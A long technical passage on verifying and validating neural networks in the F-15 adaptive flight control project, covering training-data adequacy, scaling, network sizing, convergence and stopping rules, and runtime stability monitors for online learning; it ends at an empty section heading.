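Training reduces the total error, so it can produce a network that does slightly better in common conditions and much worse in rare ones. Mackall and colleagues warn that a low mean squared error does not show that a network has learned the whole envelope. Suppose 50 of the invented network's 5,000 samples come from a rare condition, such as a high angle of attack near the speed of sound, and the average error is 60% on those samples and 4% on the rest. The overall error is then about 4.6%, which is within a 5% limit. A limit on the largest error would catch the problem, but only if the test data include the rare condition. The reviewer therefore needs a separate sample count and error figure for each condition in the hazard analysis.

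The network's purpose determines which failures the training data should include. The F-15's pre-trained network represents the undamaged aircraft, so examples from a damaged one would make it worse. The DCS has to learn about damage, but its data arrive in flight, after any review on the ground.

An online learning network such as the DCS has no finished set of examples to inspect, so the review covers the rules for accepting and grouping data. A reviewer can also check the software that prepares the data. In the IFCS, a separate module gathers incoming samples into blocks, and the DCS runs several rounds of learning on each block. Mackall and colleagues also wanted engineers to confirm that the in-flight estimates of the derivatives arrive in the proper form.

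### Scaling

The invented network's Mach number might run from 0.2 to 1.6 and its altitude from 5,000 to 50,000 feet. When inputs differ this much in size, Mackall and colleagues warn, rounding in the computer can turn a real error into zero, and the developers may wrongly believe that training succeeded. A common remedy is to map each input value v to a number between −1 and 1:

x = 2(v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − 1.

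The training program and the aircraft must use the same limits and units. An aircraft at 10,000 metres is at about 32,800 feet, which gives x = 0.24. If the software supplied the altitude in metres, the network would treat 10,000 as feet, and x would be −0.78. That value is within the normal range, so a range check would not catch the error. Mackall and colleagues cite NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter as the classic failure from inconsistent units.

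### Keeping test data separate

Developers use held-out data both to choose between networks and to test the one they choose, and they need separate data for each. If they try thirty networks and keep the one that scores best on the test set, that score is partly luck. Mackall and colleagues keep the test data separate from the training data, but do not say that the test data must also be independent of the "cross validation data" that developers use to choose a network's structure.

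Flight recordings taken a fortieth of a second apart are almost identical, so randomly splitting the rows would put near copies in both the training and test sets. The sets would then not be independent, even though they share no rows. Assigning whole flights to one set or the other reduces this problem.

The National Academies recommend that the V&V team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. For the F-15, fully independent data would have required new wind-tunnel or flight measurements, which cost far more than rerunning the simulation. A sensible compromise would be to take new measurements only where the interpolation is most doubtful, such as between 5° and 10° of sideslip.

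### What "adequate" can mean

Mackall and colleagues give one numerical rule, for the size of the training set. It ties the number of examples N to the ratio W/e, where W is the number of weights and e is the allowed error, so an error of 1% requires 100 examples per weight. The invented network, with 94 weights and constants, would need 9,400 examples for a 1% error and 1,880 for 5%. Its 5,000 samples are more than enough for 5%, but they leave 61% of the cells empty. They would still meet the rule if they all came from the same altitude, because it covers only the number of samples.

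The report describes the other requirements only in words. Training data should cover the entire domain and be representative of the data the network will receive in use. These aims can conflict, because a representative set contains few examples of rare conditions, while a set that covers the domain well needs many.

Neither the section headings of the 2007 guidance nor its publisher's description indicates that it gives a numerical threshold for adequate training data. A universal threshold would probably be wrong, because the data a network needs depend on how quickly the function changes and how much error the system can tolerate. A project can derive its own threshold from these quantities.

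Take a single input, with examples at most d degrees apart. Suppose neither the true function nor the network changes by more than L per degree, and the network's error at the examples is at most E. Every point between two examples is within d/2 of one of them. Over that distance the true function and the network can each change by at most Ld/2, so the error at any such point is at most

E + Ld.

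In the F-15's fifteen rows, the steepest slope is about 0.0011 per degree, and the permitted error, 15% of the range, is about 0.0022. Even if the network were exact at every example, d would have to be about 2° or less. Only the step from 0° to 2° is that small, and the underlying values seem to be 5° apart. The formula assumes the worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller, so this result doesn't show that the network was inaccurate. The formula does connect "adequate" to a requirement, and it makes explicit the engineers' assumption that the real coefficient never changes faster than L. They can calculate a limit on the network's slope from its weights, but they need aerodynamic knowledge to set one for the aircraft.

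The National Academies suggest a more empirical method, in which developers train the network on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy and estimate how much data they need to reach a target. This works well for estimating the quantity of data needed. However, if all the data come from the same source, the curve can flatten out while an important condition is still missing from the data.

### Data requirements in 2025

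The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies the distinction between verification and validation to the data. To verify the data, reviewers check whether they are correct, properly scaled, relevant, sufficient, and free from unwanted bias and deliberate corruption. To validate them, reviewers check whether they cover the whole intended mission and represent it statistically. These criteria include no minimum size or coverage percentage, so "sufficient" is about as open to interpretation as it was in 2002.

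The Department of Defense recommends a data card for each model, listing the data's source, purpose and collection date, every transformation, and any known limitations. Government testers can review the card and explore the data for themselves. Such a card would have given the F-15's developers an obvious place to record which networks had a reduced flight envelope.

The ISO/IEC (2025) draft on the verification and validation of AI concentrates on mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. It lists training data among the sources of complexity and warns that a system's surroundings can change and no longer match the data, but its table of contents lists no section on whether a training set is adequate. The draft went back to committee in October 2025.

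The National Academies ask for the most specific requirements. Designers would divide a system's use into scenarios and state, for each scenario and learned component, how much data they need and how the data must vary. For a self-driving car, the variations might include the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. Designers could also set stricter accuracy targets for the more dangerous scenarios, so that good results in common conditions could not make up for bad ones in rare conditions. The National Academies call this approach promising but say it still needs new tools, and they accept that nobody can confirm before deployment that the data vary in every way that matters.

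## Checking the choice of network type and structure

Good training data cannot make up for the wrong type or size of network. A reviewer therefore checks why the developers used a neural network at all, why they chose that type, and how they chose the number of layers and neurons.

### Whether the task needs a network

Enthusiasm for neural networks was high around the time of the project. *Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter built around StatSoft's software, describes their spread to any field with problems of prediction, classification or control. Paven's thesis is more careful. It opens its chapter on developing an application with the question "Are NN the solution?", before the specification, and it lists classical linear methods first among the design issues.

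A linear formula is a useful comparison. For the invented network's four inputs and four outputs, it would need only 20 numbers, and an engineer could read the effect of each input directly from them. If that formula met the accuracy limits, the developers would have no good reason to use a network.

A lookup table is the other obvious alternative, since the F-15's derivatives came from a database. With five inputs and ten points for each, a table for one derivative has 100,000 entries. At four bytes each, that is 400 kilobytes, most of the 512 kilobytes that the sample specification allowed for the software that supplied all 26 derivatives. A network with 364 weights takes about 1.5 kilobytes. This gave the F-15's designers a strong reason to prefer networks, but one that depends on the processor's memory. A later project with far more memory could use the table, which is easier to check,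 so a reviewer should ask whether a table would fit whenever a project reuses an old network.

Published comparisons may not settle the choice either. *A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1994) examined 113 articles from 1993 and 1994. A third made no quantitative comparison with a known algorithm, and only 6% gave results for more than one real-world problem. Developers who cite such an article still need to try the alternatives on their own data.

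### Matching the type to the problem

The chapter "Validation of Neural Networks Via Taxonomic Evaluation" in Taylor's 2005 volume covers evaluating a network with a taxonomy, which sorts networks by their features. A reviewer describes the problem using the same features and looks for mismatches between the problem and the network. The table applies this method to the F-15, using features that Mackall and colleagues describe.

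| Question about the task | Pre-trained network | DCS |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a correct output for each example? | Yes, from a model of the aircraft | Only estimates made in flight |
| Must the network follow changes in the aircraft? | It cannot, because its weights are fixed | It can |
| Does the right output depend on earlier events? | It uses present inputs only | Earlier data affect what it has learned |
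| Must the output vary smoothly? | It produces a smooth curve | It returns the nearest neuron's output, so the output may jump |

Different kinds of mismatch produce different symptoms. If the correct output depends on what the aircraft did a second ago, a network that uses only present inputs will keep a high training error however many neurons the developers add. A missing input has the same effect, so the reviewer has to rule that out too. A pre-trained network used where adaptation is needed would pass its tests on the undamaged aircraft but go wrong when a control surface failed. The last row matters most at the boundaries between the DCS's regions, where a small change in input can select a different neuron. Mackall and colleagues consider points near these boundaries critical for that reason.

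The labels in a taxonomy need checking too. Whether a network changes in use is a separate matter from whether it has a "teacher", meaning correct outputs to copy, but Mackall and colleagues define an online learning network as one that learns without a teacher. The DCS in the IFCS received estimates of the derivatives during flight, which served much the same purpose as a teacher's answers. A reviewer who relied on the label might not check how accurate those estimates were.

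Fiesler classified networks by their pattern of connections and argued that all of them can take a layered form. This classification is useful for naming a structure precisely, but not for judging whether the structure suits an aircraft.

The network type also limits the checks available later. According to *Beyond Feedforward*, an undated guide to verifying different kinds of network, most verification tools assume that signals flow in one direction from input to output. These tools may not work on a network with feedback. A project that picks an unusual type for slightly better accuracy can lose its best way to check the result.

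### Layers, neurons and weights

A single hidden layer with enough tanh neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range to any desired accuracy. A second layer is therefore worth adding only if it reduces the error or the number of weights. The invented network has 184 adjustable numbers with one layer of 20 neurons and 204 with two layers of ten. Mackall and colleagues report good results with one layer for a coefficient with three inputs.

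Developers can also split the outputs between networks, as the F-15's designers did. Four separate networks with five hidden neurons each would have 124 adjustable numbers in total. An engineer could then retrain the network for one derivative without changing the other three.

A network underfits when it has too few neurons or too little training to follow the real relationship, so its errors are large on both the training data and new data. A network overfits when it follows accidental features of the training examples, so its error is small on those examples and noticeably larger on new ones. In flight recordings, these features are usually sensor noise. The F-15's pre-trained network learned from a simulation, so overfitting would more likely appear as swings in its output between the data points. Zhang (2000), in *Neural Networks for Classification*, treats this trade-off between learning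 and generalisation as one of the field's main issues.

Mackall and colleagues advise training until the network reaches a minimum error with a minimum number of weights. These aims conflict because extra neurons nearly always allow a lower training error. A project can follow the advice by setting an error limit on held-out data and then looking for the smallest network that meets it. *Designing neural network architectures for pattern recognition* (2000) states that choosing the right number of neurons can also reduce the resources needed for training by orders of magnitude.

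To show that they followed the advice, developers need a log of every size they tried, with the errors on training and held-out data and the rule for stopping. The log should show that the next smaller network failed, and it should include runs from several random sets of starting weights at each size. Mackall and colleagues note that the smallest adequate network may need a very specific set of weights that is hard to find, while a larger one is often easier to train. One failed run with ten neurons may therefore mean only that the starting weights were unlucky.

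### Three sizes of the invented network

Suppose the developers train versions of the invented network with 10, 20 and 40 hidden neurons on 5,000 samples. A version with h hidden neurons has 9h + 4 adjustable numbers. The errors in this table are invented and are percentages of the output's range. The limits are 5% for the root-mean-square error and 15% for the largest error.

| Hidden neurons | Adjustable numbers | Training error | Held-out error | Largest held-out error |
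|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 5.6% | 6.3% | 19% |
| 20 | 184 | 3.4% | 4.3% | 12% |
| 40 | 364 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 17% |

The ten-neuron network underfits, since it misses the 5% limit even on its training data. Going from 20 to 40 neurons reduces the training error but raises the held-out error by 0.3 points, which suggests overfitting, although a rise this small could be chance. A better reason to reject the 40-neuron network is that its largest error exceeds the 15% limit.

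The 2002 report's rule for the size of the training set supports the same conclusion. At 5% error, it requires 1,880, 3,680 and 7,280 examples for the three sizes, so 5,000 examples are enough for at most 27 neurons. However, the developers have not yet shown that 20 neurons is the minimum, since 15 might also pass.

A reviewer can get more out of the gap between training and held-out error. Akaike's final prediction error, a standard approximation in statistics, estimates how large the gap should be. With p adjustable numbers and n independent output values in the training data,

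(held-out error)² ≈ (training error)² × (n + p)/(n − p).

The 5,000 samples have four outputs each, so n = 20,000. For the 40-neuron network, the formula predicts a held-out error of about 2.85%, far below the 4.6% in the table. To produce 4.6%, n would have to be about 800, equivalent to 200 independent samples. The formula is only approximate for neural networks, but a discrepancy this large should make the reviewer suspect that most of the samples are near copies, such as consecutive readings from a few flights. In that case, collecting more varied data might help more than using fewer neurons.

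Humphrey and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond validation*, compared networks' validation errors with their behaviour and found that the best-fitting networks did not necessarily behave as the modelled system should. The invented network's fourth output can meet the accuracy limits even with the wrong sign, so the reviewer should check that sign for every candidate before comparing their errors.

### How held-out data wear out

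Each time developers use held-out data to choose a network, those data become a less reliable test of it. Suppose the error limit is 5%, a network's true error is 5.2%, and its measured error on the held-out data varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The network has about a 9% chance of passing. If the developers train thirty such networks, and chance affects each one independently, the probability that at least one passes is about 94%. The lowest measured error among the thirty will be about 4.9% on average, although every network's true error is 5.2%.

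This can happen without cheating. Developers who adjust the number of neurons, the stopping rule or the scaling while watching the held-out error are making the same kind of selection, often without counting the attempts. A separate test set solves the problem only once. If the chosen network fails on it and the developers make changes, they need fresh test data for the next attempt. The log of attempts helps the reviewer judge how much of the chosen network's score might be due to luck. Nowotny (2014), in *Two challenges of correct validation in pattern recognition*, thought correct validation was a particular challenge for the growing number of non-experts using these methods, a group that would include many conventional software teams.

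Even an untouched test set measures performance only on the kind of data it contains. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, points out that image-recognition networks with human-level accuracy on held-out data remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool them.

### Later findings on large networks

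The 2002 report warned that a network with too many weights may not generalise well. That was conventional advice, but later experiments showed that it is not a general rule. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a network grows, its error on held-out data first falls and then rises, as the older theory predicts. The error peaks at about the size where the network can just fit every training example exactly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern later that year in large networks for image recognition and translation.

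The usual explanation is that only a few sets of weights let a network at the peak fit all the examples, noise included, and with those weights its output may swing wildly between examples. A much larger network can fit the examples exactly in many ways, and ordinary training tends to find a fairly smooth fit.

The invented network is far from that second descent. To match 20,000 output values exactly, it would need roughly 20,000 adjustable numbers, or about 2,200 hidden neurons, though fewer if many samples are nearly identical. Between 10 and 40 neurons, the older advice is still a reasonable guide. But a reviewer should not reject a network of 5,000 neurons only because it has so many weights, since its held-out error might be lower than that of the 20-neuron network.

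The better argument for small networks is that people can check them more thoroughly. For example, an engineer can calculate an upper limit on the fourth output from the network's weights, but this limit usually rises with h, so the guarantee becomes weaker even if the network becomes more accurate. The double-descent experiments also measured average performance on data like the training data, whereas an aircraft's safety may depend on the single worst error. For a flight controller, it still makes sense to choose the smallest network that meets the limits, provided the project doesn't accept a larger maximum error just to use fewer neurons.

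### A network that adds neurons in flight

The DCS can add neurons during flight, so reviewing its starting structure is necessary but not enough. Each added neuron uses more memory and lengthens the search for the neuron nearest to an input. A network that keeps adding neurons in response to noisy readings can also overfit in flight, when nobody is there to compare its errors on held-out data.

Mackall and colleagues report that the DCS software used no dynamic memory allocation, so it could not request more memory in flight, which implies that the maximum number of neurons was fixed in advance. The reviewer needs to know what the software does when it reaches that maximum. If it stops adding neurons, it may represent a newly damaged aircraft too coarsely. If it reuses old neurons, it may lose what it learned at another speed or altitude.

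If a network is limited to 200 neurons and ordinary flying has used 190 by the time a canard jams, only ten are left for the situation the network was built to handle. A test that starts with a nearly empty network would miss this problem. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* reports that the data a network learns from during use can significantly affect the system's behaviour, so testers should vary the order of events as well as the events themselves.

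Mackall and colleagues wanted the requirements to define acceptable ranges for adaptive networks, and suggested error percentages, a maximum number of learning cycles and time limits for learning. A growing network also needs a maximum size and growth rate, and a reserve of neurons for failures. Testers should repeat the accuracy and worst-case timing tests with the network at its full size.

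## Checking that training converged and that later learning stays stable

A network of the right type and size can still perform badly if its training stopped too early or settled on poor weights. Training has converged when further training barely changes the weights. Engineers can check this once, on the ground, for a pre-trained network. An online learning network keeps training in flight, so engineers also need evidence that its learning will settle again after each disturbance.

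### How training reduces the error

Most training programs minimise the mean squared error. For N examples with correct outputs t and network outputs y, this is

E = [(t₁ − y₁)² + … + (t_N − y_N)²]/N.

The outputs depend on the weights, so E does too. It helps to picture E as the height of a landscape in which every position is a different set of weights. Gradient descent finds the slope of E in the direction of each weight and moves the weight a little way downhill:

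new w = old w − η × slope,

where η is the step size. Mackall and colleagues warn that small steps can make training crawl, while large ones can carry the weights back and forth across the lowest point.

Newton's method also uses the curvature of the landscape, which is how quickly each slope changes. The curvatures form a square table called the Hessian matrix, with a row and a column for every weight. For the invented network with ten hidden neurons, it has 94 × 94 = 8,836 entries. Newton's method is fast near a minimum but may diverge elsewhere. The Levenberg-Marquardt method, which the designers used for the F-15's pre-trained network, is a compromise:

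new w = old w − (H + λI)⁻¹g.

Here w is the list of weights, H is the Hessian, g is the list of slopes and I is the identity matrix. The program adjusts λ so that every step reduces the error. When λ is large, the method takes short gradient-descent steps, and as λ approaches zero it becomes Newton's method.

All three methods can settle in a local minimum, a low point near the starting weights that is not the lowest overall. In his appendix to the 2002 report, Johann Schumann stresses that none is guaranteed to find the lowest point, the global minimum. Trying more starting weights improves the odds. If one start in five leads to an acceptable network, ten starts will all fail about 11% of the time and twenty about 1% of the time. Developers don't know that fraction in advance, but they can estimate it from a log of their runs.

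### A descent that looks finished after two steps

A made-up error with only two weights shows how easily training can seem complete:

E = ½(w₁² + 100w₂²).

Both weights start at 1, and the minimum is at zero for both. The slopes are w₁ and 100w₂, so with a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies w₁ by 0.99 and w₂ by zero.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Error | Fall in error during the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
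| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | – |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.490 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.480 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 | 0.067 | 2% |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.00005 | 2% |

The second weight reaches its target in one step, while the first, w₁, needs about 460 steps to cover 99% of the distance to its target. If the program stops when the error falls by less than 3% in a step, it stops at step 2. The error is then 99% lower than at the start, but w₁ has covered only 2% of the distance.

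On an ordinary graph of error against steps, the curve would look flat from step 1 onwards, but on a logarithmic scale it would keep falling in a straight line. A reviewer should therefore ask for the logarithmic graph.

A larger step size doesn't help much. Above 0.02, each step moves w₂ past zero and leaves it farther away than before, and at 0.03 w₂ doubles in size at every step. The best fixed step size, about 0.0198, still needs about 230 steps. Newton's method would reach the minimum in one step. Levenberg-Marquardt with λ held at 1 would halve w₁ at each step and need seven steps for the hundredfold reduction.

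The condition number, which is the largest curvature of the error divided by the smallest, measures this difficulty. Here it is 100/1 = 100. In general, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Points of equal error form ellipses around the minimum, and with a condition number of 100 each ellipse is ten times as long as it is wide. A step sized for the length of the ellipse is therefore far too long in the direction of its width.

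Schumann shows the effect on Rosenbrock's function, a standard test whose minimum lies in a curved valley. One search followed the valley to the minimum in a few steps. Another took shorter and shorter steps until it halted far from the minimum, and a third suddenly diverged. The usual version has only two variables, but its condition number at the minimum is about 2,500.

Calculating the condition number of a real network can take a lot of computation, so Schumann suggests an estimate that takes less and never exceeds the true value. A large estimate therefore proves that the problem is badly conditioned. The true value can still be large when the estimate is small, so a reviewer shouldn't accept a small estimate as evidence that training was easy.

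### How scaling affects the training

Poor scaling can create a bad condition number even when the function is trivial. Schumann trained a network with one tanh neuron to return its own input, y = x. The network computes

y = v tanh(wx),

and tanh is nearly straight only close to zero. The weight w must therefore be small enough to keep wx near zero, and v must be about 1/w to restore the original size. For inputs between −1 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, w is roughly 0.17 and v roughly 5.8. For inputs between −100 and 100 and the same permitted error, w falls to about 0.00017 and v rises to about 5,800. Schumann found that training on the wider of his two ranges was extremely slow, if it converged at all.

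Dividing the inputs and outputs by 100 before training makes the task much easier. The permitted error becomes 0.0001, and weights of about 0.017 and 58 are enough.

The choice of units also changes the path that gradient descent takes. If u = 10w₂ replaces w₂ in the two-weight example, the error becomes ½(w₁² + u²). Its condition number is 1, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. Newton's method follows the same path in either set of units. A reviewer should therefore assess the scaling and the training method together.

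Unscaled inputs can also saturate a neuron, pushing it onto the flat part of its activation curve. The slope of tanh, for example, is 1 when the neuron's weighted sum is 0 but about 0.00018 when the sum is 5. Training then barely changes the weights that feed the neuron, and the program may wrongly report convergence.

### Deciding when to stop

Mackall and colleagues ask V&V engineers to check the stopping criteria, and Schumann's appendix explains how each criterion can fail. The table applies the main criteria to the two-weight example.

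| Training stops when | How the rule can fail | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The error is below a limit | A network with tiny outputs can pass without learning | With a limit of 0.5, stops after 1 step |
| Every slope is below a limit | The result depends on the units | With a limit of 0.01, stops after 459 steps |
| A 1% change in any weight would barely change the error, in percentage terms | Rounding causes trouble when the lowest error is near zero | With a limit of 1%, never stops, because 1% off w₁ always cuts the error by 2% |
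| The weights barely change | It also stops training that is stuck on a flat area | With a limit of 2%, stops after 2 steps |
| The program has taken N steps | Training may be far from any minimum | Depends only on N |

The failure in the first row happened during work on the F-15's pre-trained network. By default, the training tool stopped when the sum of squared errors fell below 0.001, and it reported success after only 100 iterations. The network's target outputs were so small that even inaccurate outputs met this limit.

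That limit was lenient. On the fifteen rows of training data printed in the same report, a network that always returned zero would have a sum of squared errors of about 0.00022, less than a quarter of the limit. Its largest error would be 0.0073, or 51% of the range, while the specification allowed 15%. Developers should derive the stopping limit from the accuracy requirement and the size of the outputs. Until they do, a reviewer should treat any default value as unexplained.

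No single rule works for every problem, so when training stops because the weights have stopped changing or the program has used up its N steps, Schumann recommends testing whether the slopes are near zero. The Hessian can then distinguish a true minimum, where the error curves upwards in every direction, from a flat spot. A check that needs less computation is to continue training with a much stricter limit and see whether the outputs change by more than the requirement allows.

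Online learning must have a maximum number of steps, because the flight computer has a deadline. But the same number of steps can take different amounts of time. Schumann timed a library's sine function on a laptop and found that some inputs took substantially longer than others. The worst-case timing test therefore has to cover the slowest inputs as well as the largest network.

Schumann left over-training out of his discussion of when to stop training. His tests use only the training data, so a network can pass them all after it has begun to fit noise. Developers commonly guard against this by stopping when the error on held-out data starts to rise, which may be well before the weights settle. Incomplete convergence is then deliberate, and developers should record the reason for it.

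### Settling on the wrong function

Convergence shows that the training program worked, but the network may still be wrong. For example, a straight-line model, y = a + bx, trained on the curve y = x² with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, converges to a = ⅓ and b = 0. These values give the global minimum of the error, since its slope is zero there and it curves upwards in every direction. Yet the line is wrong by ⅓ in the middle and by ⅔ at each end, and further training will not improve it.

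A more flexible network could fit the curve, but it would fit faulty data just as closely. Engineers therefore need the convergence evidence alongside the accuracy tests and the data review. Poor convergence explains why a network failed to meet its limits, and retraining from the same starting point is more likely to reproduce the result if the network converged well.

### How the DCS learns in flight

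The DCS has one learning rule for the links between its neurons and another for the neurons' positions. Darrah and colleagues call the rule for links Hebbian, after the idea that a link strengthens when both its neurons respond together. Each input renews one link and multiplies the others by a forgetting constant α, and the program deletes any link that falls below a threshold θ. With α = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, for example, a link disappears after 22 inputs without renewal, which takes just over a second at 20 inputs a second.

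The Kohonen rule moves the nearest neuron a fraction ε_B of the way towards the input and moves its linked neighbours by a separate fraction. The two rules affect each other because the links determine which other neurons move, and the new positions determine which neurons are nearest to the next input and so which links survive. According to Tech Briefs, the program also inserts neurons based on accumulated error, so the number of weights can change too.

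None of this matters for a pre-trained network, because its learning ends before anyone relies on it. The DCS keeps learning during use, and its inputs may never settle. For example, a neuron with ε_B = 0.1 that receives inputs alternating between 0 and 1 will swing between about 0.47 and 0.53 for as long as the inputs continue.

Mackall and colleagues mention a learning rate of 1/t, where t is the number of inputs so far. This rate makes the neuron's position the average of its inputs, and its swings die away. But after an hour at 20 inputs a second, t is 72,000. Each input after a sudden failure would then move the neuron only 1/72,000 of the required distance, which is too slow to be useful in an emergency.

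The network is also part of a feedback loop. Its output affects the controller, the controller moves the aircraft, and software estimates new derivatives from that movement and returns them to the network. This loop was a practical concern because NASA went on to flight-test a controller that used derivatives from the online network, as Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*.

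Control engineers normally measure the safety of such a loop by its gain and phase margins, the extra amplification and delay it can tolerate before becoming unstable. Nguyen and Boskovic point out in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control* that these margins cannot be used to analyse adaptive control, because it is nonlinear. Using a linear approximation, they found that a large adaptive gain, which means faster adaptation, can reduce the phase margin. A network can therefore learn quickly and steadily while making the aircraft less stable.

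### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function makes it possible to prove that a system returns to rest without calculating every path it might take. The function assigns a number, V, to each state. V must be zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, and it must never increase as the system moves. For a marble in a bowl, V can be the marble's energy. If V never increases, a marble that starts near the bottom stays near it. If V always decreases except at the resting state, the marble also approaches the bottom.

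For a single DCS neuron and a fixed input, V can be the squared distance (v − w)². Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ε_B and therefore multiplies V by (1 − ε_B)². V always decreases when ε_B is between 0 and 1, and with ε_B = 0.1 the distance shrinks a hundredfold in 44 steps. If the input instead moves by d between steps, the distance settles at d/ε_B, or 10d in this case, and V levels off above zero. The proof for a fixed input then no longer applies, although the neuron is still following the input.

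Researchers at West Virginia University (WVU) met the same limit with whole networks. In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, Yerramalla (2005) proved that learning converges within a bounded time for the DCS and two other kinds of network when the data do not vary with time. For changing data, such as those from a damaged aircraft, he developed monitors that run during flight.

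*Stability properties of neural networks* (Fuller, Yerramalla and Cukic, 2006) describes Lyapunov stability theory as a rigorous account of a network's behaviour over every state for which the Lyapunov function is defined. This is correct, but an engineer has to find a suitable function first, and inserting a neuron changes the set of states that it must cover. Even a complete proof would show only that the learning settles, not that the derivatives are right.

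### The monitors and the F-15 simulator

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues combined two kinds of operational monitor. The first is a novelty detector for the data entering the network. It transforms a set of normal data, finds the smallest sphere that encloses the result, and flags any input that falls too far outside. The transformation lets the boundary bend around the original data. The team built the boundary from 800 points recorded during 40 seconds of undamaged flight on WVU's F-15 simulator.

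The second kind measures how well the DCS represents its data. The team wrote four "Lyapunov-like" functions, which compare distances within the network with distances in the data. Each responds to a different aspect of the two learning rules.

Liu and colleagues tested these monitors on one of the five DCS networks in the IFCS, with two simulated failures. Each run lasted about ten seconds, or 200 frames, and the failure began at frame 100:

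- **Stuck tail surface:** the left stabilator, a movable part of the tail, locked at +3°. The four functions spiked at frame 100 and approached zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds.
- **Missing wing surface:** half of the right aileron, a control surface on the wing, disappeared. The functions spiked again but took longer to fall, and the data lay further outside the normal boundary.

The novelty detector also gave its highest readings after frame 100 in both runs. The results are encouraging because the monitors reacted at the right moment and the more severe damage produced a longer recovery. However, the network recovered in both runs, and the spikes showed that it had begun to adapt, as its designers intended. The results therefore do not show that the monitors can recognise unstable learning.

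A Lyapunov-like function that jumps when the data change also cannot prove stability as a true Lyapunov function can. It is a measurement, and someone has to decide what value is dangerous. A low threshold produces false alarms during ordinary adaptation, while a high one delays the warning. Yerramalla later plotted this trade-off between missed problems and false alarms, and developed a method for predicting how many learning cycles the network needs to recover from a disturbance of a given size. A V&V engineer can compare that prediction with the time the aircraft can safely wait. Liu and colleagues leave it to the engineer to judge whether recovery is fast enough.

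Liu and colleagues proposed using the novelty detector as a filter that could block abnormal data from entering the network, but the network is meant to learn from abnormal data. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* addresses this by using the size and duration of the novelty to separate brief disturbances from real failures. This is a reasonable solution, but it delays learning by half a second if the software waits for ten abnormal frames before it accepts a failure.

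### Combining the monitors

A pilot cannot study four graphs during an emergency, so the WVU team combined the monitors' readings into one measure of confidence. Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems*, used Murphy's rule, which builds on Dempster-Shafer theory. That theory lets an analyst leave some belief undecided instead of dividing it all between "stable" and "unstable".

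Suppose one monitor assigns 0.6 to "unstable" and leaves 0.4 undecided, while another assigns 0.5 to "stable" and leaves 0.5 undecided. Dempster's basic rule multiplies the shares, so "unstable" gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, "stable" gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 remains undecided. The other 0.3 is a contradiction, so the rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.7. The result is 0.43 for "unstable", 0.29 for "stable" and 0.29 undecided.

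The basic rule assumes that the evidence comes from independent sources. If four monitors each assign 0.5 to "unstable" and leave the other 0.5 uncommitted, the combined belief is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. But the four DCS monitors all observe the same network, and if they respond to the same feature, the belief should stay close to 0.5. Murphy's rule may give a different number, but a reviewer should still ask how the team allowed for the overlap.

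The team also tried a fuzzy inference system, which converts each reading into degrees of membership in categories such as "low" or "high", applies if-then rules written by people, and turns the result into one number. The researchers were still adjusting the rules and categories when they described the method, and they planned a warning signal for pilots and engineers modelled on traffic lights. A fuzzy system is easy to read and discuss, but its output depends on where its designers set the boundaries between categories.

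Yerramalla and colleagues report that their monitoring system detected divergent learning in experiments with data from an adaptive flight control system, which goes further than the two recoveries in the earlier tests. Even so, the WVU researchers called their F-15 simulator results heuristic evidence and treated stability as a heuristic measure of correctness. The term is accurate, because a heuristic can be useful and still fail, and a few simulated failures cannot show how often this one would fail in flight.

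According to *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, stability monitors suit a network that learns from one new data point in every control cycle, but are not effective for one that learns from a buffer of stored data. For the buffered network, the researchers used a confidence measure for each output instead. The DCS that Mackall and colleagues describe learned from blocks of samples, which sounds much closer to the buffered kind. Before relying on the simulator results, a V&V engineer would have to check that the simulated network learned in the same way as the one on the aircraft.

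## Reviewing and testing the trained network

The weights of a pre-trained network are fixed when training ends, so a reviewer can examine the network like any other finished program. The evidence includes test results, plots, measurements of how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs, and rules that describe the network's behaviour. This evidence applies only to one set of weights, so the reviewer should first confirm that the product contains that set.

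### Confirming that the right weights are on the aircraft

Mackall and colleagues ask for this check when a project reuses an old network, as the F-15 team did. The invented network with ten hidden neurons has 94 numbers, or 376 bytes at four bytes each. An engineer can compute a hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if any bit changes, and compare it with a hash computed from the aircraft's memory after loading.

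A hash can't verify the weights if the flight computer stores numbers in a different format, because rounding alters the bits. The engineer then has to read the weights back and compare each one with its approved value, allowing only for rounding. Repeating the accuracy tests is a poor substitute because they can miss a wrong bit. One wrong bit in a four-byte number can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which any test would detect, but it can also change the weight by one part in eight million, which is too little for any accuracy test to detect.

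Correct weights can still give wrong outputs if the surrounding code is different. In his appendix to the 2002 report, Johann Schumann describes a mathematical library whose exponential function became very inaccurate for larger inputs when he tried it on a Lego RCX brick, a small embedded computer. An engineer should therefore run a stored set of inputs through both the approved version and the aircraft's version and compare the outputs. For the DCS, this check can cover only the starting state and the learning program.

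### Test results and plots

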